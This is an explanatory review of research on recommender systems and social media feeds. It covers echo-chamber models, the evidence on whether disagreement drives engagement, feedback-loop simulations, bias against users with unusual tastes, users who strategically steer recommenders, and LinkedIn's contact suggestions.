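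The reader needs considerable skill to benefit from this. To reach 0.58, she has to add 0.9 times Bea's opinion to 0.8 times Carl's and subtract 0.7 times her own. If she averages the three opinions instead, the random feed does better, leaving a variance of 0.69 compared with 0.73 for the similarity-first feed. The example also doesn't work on a very large platform, where the people closest to the reader must be close to one another.

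### Users who take learning into account

The similarity-first order is best for the platform because naive users ignore learning when they scroll. Users who judged a feed by their total utility would often want a different one. The next table compares three feeds of 30 posts for Ana, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.2. Near-copies have a correlation of 0.95 with her and with each other, and strangers' errors are unrelated to anyone else's.

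| Feed | Loss from disagreement | Loss from error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 near-copies | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 30 strangers | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 25 near-copies and 5 strangers | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The first few strangers bring most of the available information, and they raise average disagreement only slightly because the near-copies keep the average low. A platform would therefore have reason to include some strangers if its users stayed or left according to total utility, but a monopolist with naive users has no such reason.

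Risco and Lleonart-Anguix think competition could push platforms to show posts in the order that is best for users, though there is no simple formula for that order. If users rationally chose platforms by the total utility each feed offered, a platform with a worse order would lose them to a rival. At present people mostly join the platform their friends are on, which protects the largest one even if its feed is poor. The proposed remedy is horizontal interoperability, which would let users of one platform see posts from friends on another, much as a Gmail user can write to a Yahoo address. This remedy relies on users being able to tell which feed is better for them. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2025), a later paper by Risco with Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, finds that competition can lower welfare when some users overlook the harm that content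 does them.

### Adding one opposite account

A more direct remedy is to keep the similarity-first feed but put the user with the most negative correlation at the top. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix call this the breaking-echo-chambers algorithm. In the model, that user's post is very informative because opposite errors cancel out, as they nearly did for Ana and Cal. If the user's correlation with the reader is −0.9, the post reduces the error variance to 0.05σ², as 20 unrelated opinions would. If the correlation is −1, the reader learns the truth exactly.

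According to the 2024 version of the paper, the insertion causes no loss of conformity on a very large platform. The argument is that a reader who knows her own signal would be equally happy with a perfect copy and a perfect opposite, and would like a feed with both. This contradicts the model's assumptions. Ana doesn't know which way she is wrong, but she knows that a perfect opposite is wrong by the same amount in the other direction, so the expected squared disagreement is 4σ², the largest possible. Later work on the model dropped the claim.

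Inserting an opposite account can still be worthwhile. With the same weights as before, adding one account with a correlation of −0.9 to Ana's feed of 30 lowers her welfare by about 0.05 through extra disagreement and raises it by about 0.45 through accuracy. This assumes she reads all 30 posts. If the opposite account comes first and she logs off straight after it, no agreeable posts dilute the disagreement, which then lowers her welfare by about 1.5. The platform is also worse off, because she is more likely to log off after that post than after one from a near-copy. Placing the post lower in the feed would do less damage, but fewer people would reach it. A small platform may have no suitable opposite to insert.

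Risco and Lleonart-Anguix also doubt that real people would pay attention to a source so opposed to them. Some field evidence is more encouraging. Levy randomly offered Facebook users news outlets to add to their feeds, and the users visited those outlets' sites even when the outlets didn't match their ideology. But the model requires more than a visit, because readers have to give the opposing opinion as much weight as their own, or nearly as much.

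### Does disagreement drive people away?

The ranking depends on the assumption that people keep reading when they agree and leave when they don't. Other researchers share this assumption. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), which models how rankings shape news consumption, lists the preference for like-minded content among its "well-documented assumptions".

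Yet people often interact more with posts they disagree with. Tulane University's *Rage clicks* describes research by Daniel Mochon and his colleague Schwartz, who call this the "confrontation effect" and attribute much of it to outrage. ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, an abstract for a talk on the research, reports field studies that showed paid political posts to over half a million Americans on Facebook. Users were more likely to engage with a post for a cause that clashed with their ideology than with one for a cause that matched it. A post in favour of gun control shown to a conservative is an example of a clash. In PsyPost's *The confrontation effect revealed*, Mochon says the researchers wanted to understand why negative comments from opponents dominate many threads when it is well established that people tend to avoid opposing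 views. Both can be true if people avoid such views when they choose what to read, but respond to the ones that turn up in their feeds anyway.

*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026) found something similar for comments. The study showed posts by a racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users and randomly varied the comments underneath: none, two supportive, two opposing, or one of each. Compared with no comments, opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43 per cent and link clicks by 15 per cent. Supportive comments had little effect. This is weaker evidence against conformity than it looks, because the opposing comments disagreed with the post but not necessarily with the reader. The effect was largest in conservative areas, where many readers probably agreed with the opposing comments.

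In a related survey experiment, Donati and Song found that opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. This is relevant to the inserted opposite account because readers did not simply ignore the critics, even though the comments made Democrats angrier than Republicans. The experiment had no equivalent of θ, so we cannot tell from it whether readers' beliefs became more accurate.

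The model measures engagement by the number of posts read, and none of the measures above quite matches that. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, came closer by building a replica of a social media site. Participants in Britain and the United States had two minutes to browse a feed with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts in random order. The feed cut each post short, so the researchers could record who clicked to read the rest as well as who liked or shared it. A participant one standard deviation further to the right had about 8 per cent higher odds of opening a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one, and nearly double the odds of liking or sharing one.

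On this evidence, agreement strongly affects what people endorse and barely affects what they open. This fits poorly with a model in which agreement determines how long people read. However, Barrie and colleagues gave everyone a fixed two minutes, and the Facebook experiments measured responses to individual posts. None of them tested whether people close the app sooner after a run of posts they disagree with, which the model depends on. Political cues may also have been harder to spot in the shortened posts than on a real platform, where names and pictures reveal them.

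If outrage does keep people on a site, a platform that maximises engagement would show Ana more of Cal. Pursuing revenue would then no longer lead to a similarity-first feed, though a platform that aimed to match like-minded people would still produce one.

### How well can a platform find near-copies?

The model also assumes that the platform knows exactly how similar every pair of users is. Real platforms have to infer this from behaviour, and their predictions about individuals are often poor. The users with the highest estimated similarity will on average be less similar than estimated, because ranking by a noisy estimate tends to favour users whose similarity was overestimated.

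The result is weaker but still holds when matching is imperfect. If the platform achieves an average correlation of only 0.5, thirty opinions leave an error variance of 0.52σ², and reading more can't bring it below 0.5σ². Ana learns something, but she would still learn far more from strangers. The same is true if near-copies don't exist. Two people who read all the same articles may still differ because of their own experience, and then no correlation gets close to 1 however large the platform becomes.

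The type of data also matters. On Barrie and colleagues' evidence, likes and shares divide people by ideology much more sharply than what they read does. A platform that infers similarity from likes and shares might therefore show users a narrower feed than they would choose out of curiosity.

The model is probably too optimistic because its users know how closely everyone's errors are correlated, so Ana realises that thirty posts from near-copies have taught her almost nothing. Real readers may not discount repetition like this. In a laboratory study reported in Ohio State University's *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (2025), participants explored less of an unfamiliar subject when an algorithm controlled what they saw. SciTechDaily's *How your online feed gives you the illusion of knowing more*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that participants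 often answered test questions wrongly but were very confident. If Ana treated her thirty near-copies as independent sources, she would expect her estimate to be off by about 0.18σ, but the typical error would be about 0.98σ.

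## Simulated communities trained on their own recommendations

Recommenders infer how alike two users are from behaviour that is partly a response to earlier recommendations. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives a simple example of the resulting feedback loop. One user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. The recommender happens to show both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. After retraining, it shows them more dramas and collects more high ratings. It gets no data about horror or science fiction, so it treats two users with different tastes as the same.

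Chaney and colleagues simulated such loops to study their effects. Because they set every user's utility themselves, they could compare what users consumed with what would have served them best.

### How a simulated user chooses

Each community has 100 users, and ten new items arrive at every step. Chaney and colleagues say the simulations run for 1,000 steps, but both of their training schedules add up to 100 steps, and a later replication also used 100. Chaney and colleagues ran each simulation in ten random worlds and averaged the results.

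A list of 20 numbers describes each user's tastes, which never change, and another describes each item's attributes. Multiplying the two lists together, plus a little random variation, gives the item's utility to that user, between 0 and 1. Some tastes are common and others rare, but the attributes are spread evenly enough for everyone to find something suitable.

At each step, every user consumes exactly one item that they have not had before. They choose the item with the highest value of

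known utility / (position in the list)^0.8

Known utility, the part P that the user can foresee, averages 98 per cent of the total, so these users rarely misjudge an item. They choose badly because they discount items lower in the list. An item in tenth place counts for only 0.16 of its known utility, so users choose a first-place item with a known utility of 0.1 over a tenth-place item with 0.6. The recommender affects users almost entirely through what it puts at the top. Real recommenders can also help people by pointing out things they could not have judged for themselves, but this set-up leaves little room for that benefit.

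Chaney and colleagues compared six recommenders:

- Popularity gives everyone the same list, with the most consumed items first.
- Content filtering matches items' attributes to the tastes it has learned for each user.
- Matrix factorisation infers tastes and attributes from behaviour alone.
- Social filtering relies on what a user's contacts consumed. The simulation links people with similar tastes, so this works much like collaborative filtering with nearest neighbours.
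- Random puts the items in random order.
- Ideal ranks items by their true utility to the user.

All six mix the newest items into their lists, to represent things that people come across elsewhere.

### Training once and training at every step

In the first schedule, users see only new items in random order for 50 steps. The recommender then trains once on the resulting behaviour and runs for another 50 steps. In the second, the random-order period lasts ten steps, and the recommender retrains at each of the remaining 90 steps on all the data so far. A growing share of that data consists of choices its own lists influenced.

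Chaney and colleagues matched each user with the most similar user in the recommender's representation. They measured homogenisation as how much more the pair's consumed items overlapped than they would have under ideal recommendations. Suppose Ana's match is Ben, each has consumed 100 items, and they have 40 in common. Their Jaccard index is 40/160, or 0.25. If they would have had only 20 in common under ideal recommendations, their index would have been 20/180, or 0.11, so the excess is 0.14.

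Recommenders that trained once raised the overlap in users' behaviour slightly above the ideal level, and it then fell back. With retraining, every recommender except the random one made behaviour more similar than ideal utility required. This excess kept growing over the cycles, with no corresponding gain in utility.

Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random to see whether the whole population was converging. Again, every retrained recommender except the random one homogenised users more than the ideal recommender did, with popularity exceeding it by the most and content filtering by the least. Matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised the paired users by similar amounts, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items, so overlap between users was a poor guide to how consumption was spread across items.

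### Did homogenisation cause the loss of utility?

Under every recommender, users whose utility fell further below what ideal recommendations would have given them tended to be more homogenised. Chaney and colleagues attribute these losses to homogenisation when they summarise their claims, but the simulation does not establish that homogenisation caused them.

A poor model of a user's tastes could both lower their utility and make their consumption more like other people's. Suppose Ana has rare tastes that matrix factorisation captures badly. The majority's favourites fill the top of her list, so she gets less utility and consumes more of what other people consume. Making her list different from everyone else's would help her only if the new items suited her better.

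The way homogenisation is measured could add to the association. If the recommender misjudges Ana, it may pair her with someone whose tastes are different from hers. The two would share very little under ideal recommendations, so the amount to subtract is small and her homogenisation score goes up. To test for causation, a researcher would have to change how much users overlap while keeping the quality of their recommendations the same. Chaney and colleagues varied the recommender and the training schedule, which affect both overlap and quality.

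They also tried giving some training data more weight to correct for the recommender's influence. In a preliminary test with retraining, this could both raise utility and reduce homogenisation. That result fits either explanation, because a better model of people's tastes would improve both.

### A replication and a changed line of code

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) repeated the simulation with a software tool they had built for such studies. They worked from the published description without asking for the original code, and ran 400 trials of each recommender. Their results were "qualitatively similar" to the original ones. Homogenisation was much greater with repeated training, and the random recommender stayed close to the ideal.

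The replication was not fully independent of the original results. The original description left some details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance, so Lucherini and colleagues tried many versions and chose the one whose results came closest to the original. The replication confirms that the published model can produce the published findings, but it is weaker evidence that similar models would produce them too.

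*Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a separate paper by the same four researchers, describes one of those versions. The researchers had at first misread the method and paired each user with the person whose true tastes were most similar. This is a reasonable choice, because the pairs then stay the same throughout the run and for every recommender. The two versions differ by one line out of hundreds but lead to different conclusions. With pairs based on true tastes, matrix factorisation and content filtering homogenised users less than the ideal recommender did.

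For example, suppose the recommender represents Ben as the user most like Ana, but Cal's true tastes are closer to hers. All three have consumed 100 items.

| Pair | Items shared under the recommender | Items shared under ideal recommendations | Difference in Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 40 | 20 | +0.14 |
| Ana and Cal | 30 | 50 | −0.16 |

Ana's consumption is the same in both rows. The recommender shows her and Ben much the same items, so pairing them favours a finding of too much overlap. She ought to share a lot with Cal, so pairing her with Cal instead favours a finding of too little.

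The random pairs in the original study avoid both kinds of selection, so the finding that the population as a whole converged is more reliable than the finding about nearest neighbours. The results are also compatible, because an imperfect recommender can give strangers too much in common while giving people with nearly identical tastes too little.

Lucherini and colleagues found another weakness in the Jaccard index when they extended the simulation to include creators, who adjusted their new items towards whatever users had consumed. Each creator's output narrowed over time, even under random recommendations. If two creators drift towards each other, their separate audiences consume increasingly similar things, but the index stays at zero because the audiences share no items. The team therefore measured the distance between two users' average consumed items. This distance grew beyond the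 ideal level, which they interpreted as homogenisation, although a larger distance would normally mean users were growing apart.

### What a simulation can establish

Winecoff and colleagues compare simulations of this kind to laboratory experiments. Their example of a good one is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is unrealistic in almost every detail but shows that a single preference about neighbours is enough to divide a whole simulated city. Similarly, Chaney and colleagues' random pairs show that recommenders can make people's consumption too similar even when everyone knows what they like and nobody's tastes change. We cannot infer from the simulation how large the effect is on any real service.

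*Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) argues for simulation on the grounds that researchers can create two worlds that differ in only one chosen respect, whereas real services differ in many at once. It adds that researchers still have much to learn about tuning and validating such models. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) argues that a recommender that does well in simulation may still fail in practice, but one that does badly in simulation probably needs reworking. I think this is too strong for Chaney and colleagues' case, where the verdict on matrix factorisation depends on how the researcher pairs the users.

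### Is the feedback loop to blame?

Comparing training once with retraining does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the two schedules also differ in other ways. The recommender that trained once learned from 50 steps of randomly ordered items, while the retrained one had ten. The recommender that trained once could also recommend only the 500 items that existed when it trained, and users never consumed an item twice.

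Krauth and colleagues ran a cleaner test after rebuilding Chaney and colleagues' environment. They compared two versions of matrix factorisation. One learned from users' ratings of the items it recommended. The other made recommendations in the same way but learned from ratings of randomly chosen items, so its past recommendations could not distort its data. They then measured how much the recommended items overlapped across all pairs of users, and subtracted the overlap under ideal recommendations.

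The version without feedback homogenised users more in this environment, but the version with feedback did so in a second environment based on real film ratings from the MovieLens website. Krauth and colleagues conclude that feedback can reduce homogenisation, and that the amount of data and the assumptions built into the model can affect it more than feedback does.

They also tested a correction for feedback, which gives more weight to ratings of items that the recommender was unlikely to show. The correction made predictions and rankings more accurate in both environments. It reduced homogenisation in the MovieLens environment but increased it in the one based on Chaney and colleagues' work. That increase, alongside more accurate rankings, is evidence against treating homogenisation as a measure of lost utility.

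*When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) modelled users who favour whatever confirms their existing views, and found that more accurate recommendations tended to increase homogenisation. Offering more items and categories reduced the effect.

### Simulations that start from real histories

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of behaviour, starting from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They used eight recommenders, which retrained every month, and varied how often users followed the recommendations.

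On Amazon, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average Jaccard index between users when everybody always followed them, compared with nobody following them. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15 per cent, and one recommender slightly reduced the overlap. Barlacchi and colleagues think Last.fm's sparser data explain the difference, since its users had 9,254 artists to choose from and the Amazon customers had 1,448 items. One of those three Amazon recommenders also shifted demand towards a few products. When the share of choices following its recommendations rose from 20 to 80 per cent, coffee purchases grew by 36 per cent and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86 per cent.

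Each person's consumption also became less varied over the two years, whatever share of the recommendations they followed. This happened even when they followed none, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. When these simulated users choose for themselves, 40 per cent of the items they consider are generally popular and another 40 per cent are their own past favourites, which would narrow their habits anyway.

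Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, retrained eight algorithms over 50 rounds on four sets of real data. The variety of items that users collectively received fell over time with almost all the algorithms. Re-ranking the lists to counter the bias towards popular items had a lasting effect on a dense set of film ratings, but often little effect on sparse data. However, the simulated users picked one of their 30 recommendations at random and rated it about four out of five, whatever it was. No algorithm could learn from a bad recommendation, which probably makes the feedback loop look stronger than it is.

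Neither study measures user utility, so while they can show that overlap rose or variety fell, they can't show whether behaviour became more alike than people's preferences warranted.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) defines utility as an item's quality minus the distance between its genre and the user's taste. Everyone benefits from quality, so some convergence on the same hits is good for users. Users who follow only similar people learn less than they could about quality, but following the whole crowd teaches them too little about what suits them. In the simulation, recommendations based on past consumption made different users' average genres more alike but hardly changed how varied each person's own consumption was. Researchers who study podcasts and films on live services also have to distinguish diversity between users from diversity within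 each user's consumption.

### When engagement comes from dissatisfaction

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses a toy model to test engagement as a proxy. The recommender suggests people instead of items. Users are either cooperators or defectors, and they play the prisoner's dilemma with their contacts. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy contacts who score well. They can also ask the recommender to replace contacts, but they only replace defectors.

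Engagement is the number of these requests, and welfare is the number of cooperators at the end. The two conflict by design, because a community of only cooperators has no reason to use the recommender. Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise requests and others to maximise cooperation, in communities of 10 to 500 users. The engagement maximisers generally left few cooperators. The exception, which Carvalho doesn't explain, was the community of 30, where about half the users ended up cooperating, a high share compared with what simple rules achieved.

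Carvalho also let recommenders compete for 1,000 users, who tended to copy successful contacts' choice of recommender. Training was impractical at this size, so two simple rules replaced the trained recommenders. The first suggested random people and represented the engagement maximiser, while the second suggested random cooperators. Used alone, the first led to 6 per cent cooperation and the second to 52 per cent. When the second started with a tenth of the users and the first with the rest, the second ended up with about 56 per cent of users, and 47 per cent of the population cooperated. This suggests that competition between recommenders may help cooperation, but the losing recommender had not been trained to maximise anything. The mixed community also made almost six times as many requests as the one that used only the supposed engagement maximiser.

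Another of Carvalho's rules matches users by similarity, suggesting cooperators to cooperators and defectors to defectors. It spread cooperation less effectively than random suggestions did. Carvalho suspects that the rule separates the two groups, leaving defectors with fewer cooperators to copy, but did not test this.

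## Users whose tastes few others share

In the simulated communities, the users who lost the most utility also tended to be the most homogenised, perhaps because recommenders misjudge people with rare tastes. In *Collaborative filtering algorithms are prone to mainstream-taste bias*, Analytis and Hager (2023) used real ratings to test five algorithms for this weakness: neighbour methods that compare users or items, two kinds of matrix factorisation, and EASE, a newer method that compares items.

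The ratings covered films from MovieLens, 100 jokes from the Jester dataset, and photographs of faces. Everyone in the joke and face data had rated every item, so differences in how many items people rated can't explain the results there. Analytis and Hager hid a fifth of each user's ratings and measured how often an algorithm put two hidden items in the same order as the user did. They used this as a stand-in for user utility, and guessing would score 50 per cent. The table gives the results for the neighbour method that compares users.

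| | Average user | Worst-served 1% | Best-served 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 65% | 43% | 82% |
| Faces | 71% | 46% | 80% |
| Jokes | 66% | 45% | 80% |

The other four algorithms produced similar results, with gaps of 34 to 40 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served users. The worst-served users would have been better off with recommendations in random order.

Comparing only the users at the extremes exaggerates the gap, because some of them are there by luck. A user with 20 ratings has only four hidden at a time, which make six pairs. But luck can't explain the whole gap, because two features of a user's tastes predict who gets poor recommendations.

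A user's mean taste similarity is the average Pearson correlation between their ratings and everyone else's, and dispersion is the standard deviation of those correlations. Suppose Dee's ratings have no correlation with anybody's, while Eli's have a correlation of 0.6 with half the users and −0.6 with the other half. Both have a mean similarity of zero, but only Eli has people to learn from. Researchers call users like Dee "grey sheep".

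Together, the two features explained 72 to 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy between users for faces, and 64 to 86 per cent for jokes, depending on the algorithm. For films they explained 54 per cent with the user-based neighbour method but only 12 per cent with one kind of matrix factorisation. Six features from earlier research, including how many items a user had rated and how popular those items were, explained at most 24 per cent.

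Dispersion alone explained almost nothing for films, possibly because the data were sparse. Two people who have rated only two films in common usually have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, whatever their tastes.

### Why the predictions fail

A neighbour method gives more weight to more similar users, but many poor matches can still outweigh a few good ones. Suppose a recommender uses 50 neighbours for everyone. Ana's tastes are common, and all 50 of hers have a correlation of 0.6 with her. Fay has only five neighbours that close, and the other 45 have a correlation of 0.1. Fay would give a certain film five stars, as her five good matches did, but the other 45 gave it two. Her predicted rating is

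(5 × 0.6 × 5 + 45 × 0.1 × 2) / (5 × 0.6 + 45 × 0.1) = 3.2

If only one of the five has seen the film and poor matches fill the empty places, the prediction drops to about 2.3. Using fewer neighbours would help Fay but would make Ana's predictions less stable.

Analytis and Hager found that users who reliably disagree with everyone, those with a mean similarity below zero and low dispersion, tended to get results worse than chance. These users ought to be easy to serve, because the recommender could reverse the crowd's ranking. Analytis and Hager don't test why this happens. One plausible reason is that an algorithm with few good matches falls back on what most people like, which is the wrong order for these users.

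Training can make the problem worse. Li points out that recommenders usually learn by minimising error averaged over all users, so the majority dominates. Suppose an algorithm orders 70 per cent of pairs correctly for 95 users and 45 per cent for the other five, an average of 68.75 per cent. A change that raised accuracy by one percentage point for each of the 95 and lowered it by ten for each of the five would still increase the average, so a designer who looked only at the average would adopt it.

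The average may also rise because badly served people leave. *Stay or Stray* (2026) models a majority and a niche group who use a service more when it matches their preferences. Once the majority's share passes a threshold, the niche group eventually stops using the service. In the example above, average accuracy would rise to 70 per cent if the five left.

### What the repairs cost

One solution is to give errors on unusual users more weight during training. Li tried this and found that the accuracy of a user's recommendations was a better basis for setting the weights than other measures of how mainstream the user was. Another of Li's methods, which also learns from written reviews, improved recommendations for unusual users without making them worse for mainstream ones, but it only works where people write reviews.

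*Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving the most weight to niche users who are also very active. It defines a niche user as one whose chosen items are less popular than the typical user's. Such a user may still have many similar users, since a thousand people may love the same obscure books. In the paper's three datasets, active niche users made up about a quarter of users and produced 38 to 45 per cent of recorded behaviour. Adding data from these users improved recommendations for the whole population more than adding data from any other group did.

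Their method, PAIR, adjusts the weight of active users and unpopular items. They measured recall, the share of a user's hidden items that appeared in the top 20 recommendations. With matrix factorisation, PAIR raised recall by an average of 20 per cent for all users and 23 per cent for niche users. With a more advanced neural network, the overall gain was 1.2 per cent. A rival method that moves unpopular items up the finished list reduced recall by about 10 per cent on average.

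Helping niche users need not make recommendations worse for the majority, but it is less clear that PAIR's focus on active users produced the benefit. An older method that adjusts only for item popularity matched PAIR exactly on one dataset and slightly beat it on another when both were used with matrix factorisation. PAIR also gives less weight to users who are less active, and an average over all niche users could hide a loss among them.

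Another approach is to train the algorithm to minimise prediction error plus a measure of unfairness. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) proposes four such measures, each comparing two groups of users. Value unfairness measures how far predictions run too high for one group and too low for the other. If they are half a point too low for women and half a point too high for men on every item, value unfairness is 1. Absolute unfairness compares only the size of the errors, so it is zero in this case.

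Yao and Huang tested the idea on a simulated course recommender in which 10 per cent of users were women who liked science and technology and 40 per cent were women who didn't, with the proportions reversed for men. A penalty on value unfairness reduced it from 0.65 to 0.25 and lowered the squared prediction error from 0.32 to 0.13. The main drawback was training time, which rose from about 13 to 44 seconds in one test. But on real film ratings, the same penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223, with almost no change in accuracy.

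The choice of measure matters too. An older penalty, which pushes the average prediction for each group towards the same value, increased value unfairness in the simulation because the men and women really did prefer different courses. An algorithm penalised for the gap between groups can also close it by serving the better-off group worse. The prediction error in the objective discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

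These penalties require the designer to know who belongs to which group. Yao and Huang grouped people by gender, but no label identifies Dee as a grey sheep. A designer could instead group users by mean taste similarity, although those with the lowest similarity may have little in common with each other.

### Users who steer their own recommendations

People with unusual tastes can also try to correct the recommender themselves. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) note that developers commonly assume people react only to the item in front of them. A strategic user also considers how the algorithm will use that reaction.

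Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) treat this as a signalling game in *Recommending to Strategic Users*. The recommender commits to a policy and shows new users some content, and the users choose what to consume knowing that their choices will shape later recommendations. They tend to exaggerate what sets them apart, which affects minorities in particular. Fay might enjoy a hit song but skip it, because playing it would make her look like everyone else. One remedy, listed in an abstract from Caltech's Linde Institute for a talk on this work, is to tell users that the recommender will ignore universally liked content when it works out their tastes, so Fay could play the hit without making her recommendations worse.

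Steering a recommender can take users a lot of effort. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models people who choose deliberately whether to start on something but stop on impulse. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but gets absorbed in a favourite singer. Suppose the singer keeps this person listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 10. An algorithm that maximises listening time will recommend the singer unless the user refuses the singer's songs more than two-thirds of the time.

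Refusing a recommendation gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. In the model, users who look less far ahead end up following the algorithm's goal instead of their own. People with other tastes make steering the algorithm harder, because they influence what it shows by default. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan.

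### Users who steer other people's recommendations

Under collaborative filtering, one person's behaviour also affects what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models users who exploit this. Its recommender works much like matrix factorisation. It breaks the table of ratings into patterns and drops any whose strength, or singular value, is no higher than a threshold. The threshold represents the limits on how much the recommender can learn. If n users each give one item a rating of r and show no interest in anything else, the strength of that pattern is r × √n.

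For example, suppose 90 readers rate a popular book 5, ten readers rate a niche book 5, and neither group has any interest in the other's book. The two patterns have strengths of about 47.4 and 15.8. With a threshold of 20, the recommender drops the weaker pattern and has no information about what the ten readers like, so it shows them the popular book. Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the two groups like entirely different items, the threshold falls between the strengths of their patterns, and users behave honestly, the recommender shows the majority their favourites and the minority items they don't want.

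Now suppose 45 of the majority act as though they would rate the niche book 4. The weaker pattern's strength rises to about 22.5, so the recommender keeps it, and the niche book is recommended to the ten readers. The 45 still see the popular book because they rate it higher. But if all 90 did the same, the strength would fall to about 12.2. Almost everyone who rated the niche book would also have rated the popular one, so the recommender would have difficulty distinguishing the two audiences.

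A campaign therefore has to choose carefully how many people take part and how much they exaggerate. Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm for finding a level of exaggeration that works for a given set of participants. The algorithm requires estimates of the recommender's threshold and of other people's preferences, which ordinary users would find hard to get.

The platform benefits as well. In the example, the total value of the recommendations rises from 450 to 500, while engagement, measured as the sum of all ratings, rises from 500 to 680. Most of the extra engagement doesn't reflect extra value. The model also leaves out the time that the 45 spend on a book they don't like.

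Fedorova and colleagues tested a looser version of this strategy on data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to pick two books for a reader from a list of four, then retrained it after adding books by ten little-read authors to the shelves of 80 per cent of the readers who liked popular books. Before retraining, the model recommended Matthew Crow's book to only one of the 15 test readers who had shelved it; afterwards, it recommended the book to all 15. Results for the other nine authors also improved, and overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2 per cent.

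Real campaigns are unlikely to recruit 80 per cent of readers. The test also counted only people who had shelved the target books, so the retrained model may have recommended those books just as strongly to readers who didn't want them.

### What a like measures

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether real people steer recommenders. It analysed how 657 participants used a music player built for the study. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. The player chose songs at random whatever participants did, so the groups differed only in their beliefs about the algorithm. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second 6.4.

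Some participants may have pressed the buttons because they thought the researchers wanted them to. But the group that heard about listening time used the buttons less than a group that received no information, even though the listening-time instructions didn't mention likes. The half of all participants who were promised personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and spent less time on each song, as if they were training the algorithm instead of enjoying the music.

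When Cen and colleagues asked participants about the services they normally use, about 47 per cent described steering them. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its ten attempts seem to have varied widely. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 Americans and found that 68 had deliberately engaged with something to see more like it, 62 had avoided something to see less, and 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds. Neither study tested whether people with unusual tastes do this more, or whether it gets them better recommendations.

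The participants' explanations show that a recommender can misjudge which songs people enjoy if it takes a like, or the absence of one, literally. One person withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to keep similar artists from filling their feed. Another gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band.

Steering also makes algorithms harder to compare. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm might get more likes because people enjoy its recommendations less and are working harder to change them. A platform that judged the algorithm by engagement would count the extra likes as a success.

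The similarity measure is also less accurate when users differ in how often they click "like". Suppose two listeners love the same ten songs, but one clicks "like" on all ten to train the algorithm and the other does so on only five. The Jaccard index of their likes is 0.5, although their tastes are identical.

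## LinkedIn's contact suggestions and finding a job

LinkedIn, a professional social network, suggests new contacts to its members through a feature called People You May Know. Many members hope their contacts will help them find work, and LinkedIn can observe whether this happens because members list their employers. Between 2015 and 2019, the company tested versions of the feature that differed in how close the suggested people were to the member. Researchers used those tests to study whether the closest contacts are the most useful. They measured user utility by job mobility, meaning a move to a contact's employer or, in some analyses, the number of jobs a member applied for.

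### What the ranking predicts

In *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022), Friedberg, Yao and colleagues, who worked at LinkedIn, describe how the site ranks its People You May Know suggestions. One model estimates how likely the member is to invite the candidate, and another how likely the candidate is to accept. Two more predict how much the pair will interact once connected and how active the candidate will be on LinkedIn afterwards. A formula combines these predictions, which are all about engagement, not jobs, into a score. Facebook's feature of the same name has a similar aim. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, it scores each profile by how likely the user is to engage with it.

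Similarity enters LinkedIn's score through mutual connections, the contacts two people share. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2022), the study of LinkedIn's tests, lists the number of mutual connections among the ranking's most important inputs.

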